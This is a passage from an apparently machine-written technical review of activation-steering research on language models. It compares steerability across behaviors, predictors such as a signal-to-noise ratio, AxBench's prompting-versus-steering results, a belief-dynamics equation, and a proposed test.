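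Steerability depended more on the behavior than on the model. Tan and colleagues ranked the datasets by steerability in Llama-2-7b-Chat and in Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, and the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.77. The identity cannot explain such a ranking, because it holds equally well for the behaviors at the top and bottom.

They also built vectors from plain prompts and applied them to prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Datasets that were easy to steer in one setting tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But vectors transferred somewhat less well when the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings. This is a problem for engineers, who usually want steering to produce behavior the model does not already show.

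Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the activations. They built vectors for 36 of these datasets in Llama 2 from 250 questions each and tested them on 500 others. Steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Where steering worked well, the activation differences for individual questions pointed in much the same direction as their average. In the six datasets hardest to steer, the differences were scattered, some at right angles to the average.

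A prediction would need this kind of agreement, but the differences were not quite the shifts in the theorems. A shift compares the same query with and without earlier text. Here the compared activations came from the last token, which was the answer itself, so the query changed from "A" to "B" while the text before it stayed the same. Braun and colleagues also built vectors from instructions and worked examples, which is closer to the theorems' setting, but they did not use those vectors to test whether agreement predicts which behaviors can be steered.

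The researchers tried seven kinds of prompt for each behavior. The resulting vectors had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet no kind of prompt clearly worked best. Quite different vectors can evidently produce about the same average effect, so a vector's success does not show that it is the direction the model uses.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis on the same datasets, lists several possible reasons for the failures. A single direction may be too simple for some behaviors, or the right direction may change with topic and style. The vector may push activations into regions that later layers were not trained on. The strength that works may also vary between inputs, so no single strength would work for all of them, even if every shift pointed the same way.

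### Predicting steerability from activations

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) is the study closest to a real prediction. They used six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. They computed the steering vector and several measurements of the activations from one half of each dataset, and the steerability score from the other half.

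Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}.$$

The numerator is the squared length of the steering vector $\mu$. The denominator adds the variation in activations among examples that show the behavior to the variation among examples that do not. The ratio is high when the two groups are far apart and each is compact. Its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in the six models. The average cosine similarity between individual differences and the steering vector correlated with steerability almost as strongly, at 0.63 to 0.82.

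Each data point in these correlations was a combination of a dataset and a layer, so the correlations can reflect differences between layers as well as between behaviors. Comparing layers for the same behavior helps with choosing a layer, but predicting which behaviors can be steered requires comparing behaviors at the same layer. Bhattarai and Alhanai therefore also removed the differences between layers, and the correlation for the signal-to-noise ratio was still 0.74.

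A separate experiment used artificial activations built from a known direction plus many interfering ones. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched the known direction. This suggests that steering fails when the average difference misses the direction that matters, though nobody knows the true directions in a real model.

The result is good evidence that activations carry information about steerability. It is weaker as a forecast, because Bhattarai and Alhanai report correlations over all their behaviors and did not fit a formula on some of them and apply it to the rest. They also acknowledge that separation and steerability could have a common cause. One candidate is the length of the vector. A longer vector moves the activations further at the same strength, and its length is also in the numerator of the ratio. If the vectors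 keep their original lengths, as they usually do, some of the correlation may only reflect larger shifts in the activations.

The signal-to-noise ratio should also have to predict steerability better than an easier method, which is to look up the behavior's steerability in another model. Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between two models, so this method would work fairly well. The rank correlations for the ratio were between 0.62 and 0.79. The datasets and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it does not obviously favor the ratio.

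### Prompting against steering in longer answers

All of these studies scored a choice between two answers, so they cannot show whether a vector's effect lasts through a longer answer. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested longer answers and compared steering directly with prompting. It used each method to make two Gemma 2 models work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers of up to 128 tokens, with 500 concepts for each of two layers per model.

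Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so one low grade pulls it down sharply. An answer that mentions the bridge in perfect English but ignores the question gets 0 for following the instruction, which makes its overall score 0. For the steering methods, the researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

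Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The detection score in the table is the chance that a method ranks a random text that contains the concept above a random text that doesn't.

| Method | Detecting the concept (0.5 is chance) | Producing the concept (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a low-rank form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
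| ReFT-r1, a trained direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Average difference of activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

These results are strong evidence against the idea that whatever can be prompted can also be steered, at least with the usual method. Prompting scored almost four times as high as steering with the average difference of activations on the same concepts. The gap was wider in the larger model, where prompting improved considerably but steering barely improved.

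The linear probe, a direction trained to tell texts with the concept from texts without it, was among the best methods at detection and among the worst at steering. This is compatible with Bhattarai and Alhanai's finding that better separation goes with better steering, because they used one method on many behaviors, while Wu and colleagues compared methods on the same concepts. Wu and colleagues showed that a direction can separate activations well even if pushing activations along it steers poorly.

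With every method, raising the steering strength made the model worse at following instructions. In the earlier layers, the steered concept became more prominent up to a point and then less so.

Still, a bad score for one method does not prove that no vector would work. ReFT-r1 also adds a single direction, although by an amount that depends on the text, and it scored more than twice as high as the average difference because training adjusted the direction to produce the desired answers. In the earlier layer of the smaller model, it came close to prompting, with 0.633 against 0.698. The sparse autoencoder result has also improved. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and each feature supplies a direction for steering. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) chose and labeled these features with a supervised procedure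 and came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, which is still well below prompting in Wu and colleagues' table.

Whether a behavior can be steered therefore depends partly on how people look for the vector. Heyman and Vandeputte's trained interventions, which did well against prompting on two of three benchmarks, also support this. The equivalence gives a vector for each token, but no reason to expect that averaging those vectors would work better than training one.

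### Prompting and steering as changes in belief

The best case for a predictive link between prompting and steering does not use the theorems at all. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turn the idea that both change a model's beliefs into an equation. If $p$ is the probability that the model answers as a given persona would, then

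$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $m$ is the steering strength and $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt. The other four parameters are fitted to data. The starting belief is $b$, the effect of steering is $a$, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ describe how fast the evidence builds up. When $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, each example counts for less than the one before.

Suppose $a = 1$, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, the right-hand side is $-4 + \sqrt N$, so the model needs 16 examples before it is as likely to answer in character as not. Steering at strength 1 reduces this number to 9, and strength 2 reduces it to 4. Steering against the persona at strength −1 raises it to 25.

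Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, including narcissism and moral nihilism. The prompts contained up to 128 yes-or-no questions answered in character. For each persona, they fitted the four numbers with some steering strengths left out, then predicted the model's answers at those strengths. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98. For the number of examples at which the model switches to the persona, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.97.

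The equation could have failed. In the example, it predicts that a model steered at strength 2 needs 4 examples. If researchers fitted the equation's numbers at other strengths and then found that the model needed 8, the equation would be wrong. It would also be wrong if steering worked only when the prompt already contained examples, because it adds the two effects. A token patch cannot fail this way, because it reproduces the result whether the model needed 4 examples or 8.

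So prompting and steering do seem to combine in an orderly way, at least for these personas, but this does not yet tell us which behaviors can be steered. When a model chooses between two answers, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the difference between their logits, so $a$ is the same slope that Tan and colleagues call steerability. Bigelow and colleagues have to measure it for each persona before they can predict anything. If a behavior did not respond to steering, the fit would give $a = 0$, and the equation could still describe the effect of examples perfectly. Bigelow and colleagues did find models, such as phi-4-mini, in which steering had no clear effect.

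The researchers also chose behaviors that they expected to respond both to steering and to a long list of examples, which made the equation more likely to fit. The response was steady only at strengths from −3 to 3 for some personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for others. The equation also fits averages over many questions better than single answers. An average effect of 1 could come from three questions with effects of 2.5, 1 and −0.5, where the last moves in the wrong direction, as many did in the earlier studies.

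Another result from Bigelow and colleagues complicates turning a prompt's effect directly into a vector. They computed steering vectors from prompts with several examples and from prompts with a single question, and scaled them to the same length. The vectors from several examples had the weaker effect, even though more examples have a stronger effect in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues do not know why.

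### A test that would link the two

An experiment could test whether the shifts in the theorems predict anything about steering. Researchers would start with, say, 60 behaviors that a model reliably shows when prompted, since the claim is about behaviors that prompts can produce. These would include tones, personas, output formats and invented facts. For each behavior, they would run a few hundred queries with and without the prompt, record the shifts at each layer and compute $R$, the share of the shifts that the average shift accounts for.

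If the comparison run contains no prompt, much of the shift may come from the mere presence of earlier text. Suppose two queries shift by $(5,1)$ and $(5,-1)$, so that $R$ is 0.96. If an unrelated prompt of the same length shifts both by $(5,0)$, the part due to the behavior is $(0,1)$ for one query and $(0,-1)$ for the other. $R$ for these parts is 0, and no fixed vector will help. Subtracting the shift that a neutral prompt causes would remove this problem.

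The researchers would next add the average shift as a steering vector at several strengths and test it on new queries. They should record the slope, the share of queries that move the wrong way, and the quality of long answers, graded as in AxBench. Then they would fit a simple formula from $R$ to these results on 30 of the behaviors and use it to predict the results for the other 30. Whole behaviors have to be held out because layers and queries from the same behavior resemble one another, so accurate predictions for them would be weak evidence that the formula works on a new behavior.

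The predictions would also have to beat simpler baselines, such as the length of the steering vector, how often the unprompted model already shows the behavior, how well the prompt works, the signal-to-noise ratio of Bhattarai and Alhanai, and the behavior's steerability in a different model. If $R$ did better than all of these, it would be worth measuring before building a steering vector, although researchers can record shifts without using the theorems. If it did no better, the theorems would still be true but would not help researchers choose what to steer.

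Some behaviors might be hard to steer even though their shifts agree closely. These would be worth examining, because the other measurements could show whether the response broke down as the steering strength increased or faded as the answer grew longer.
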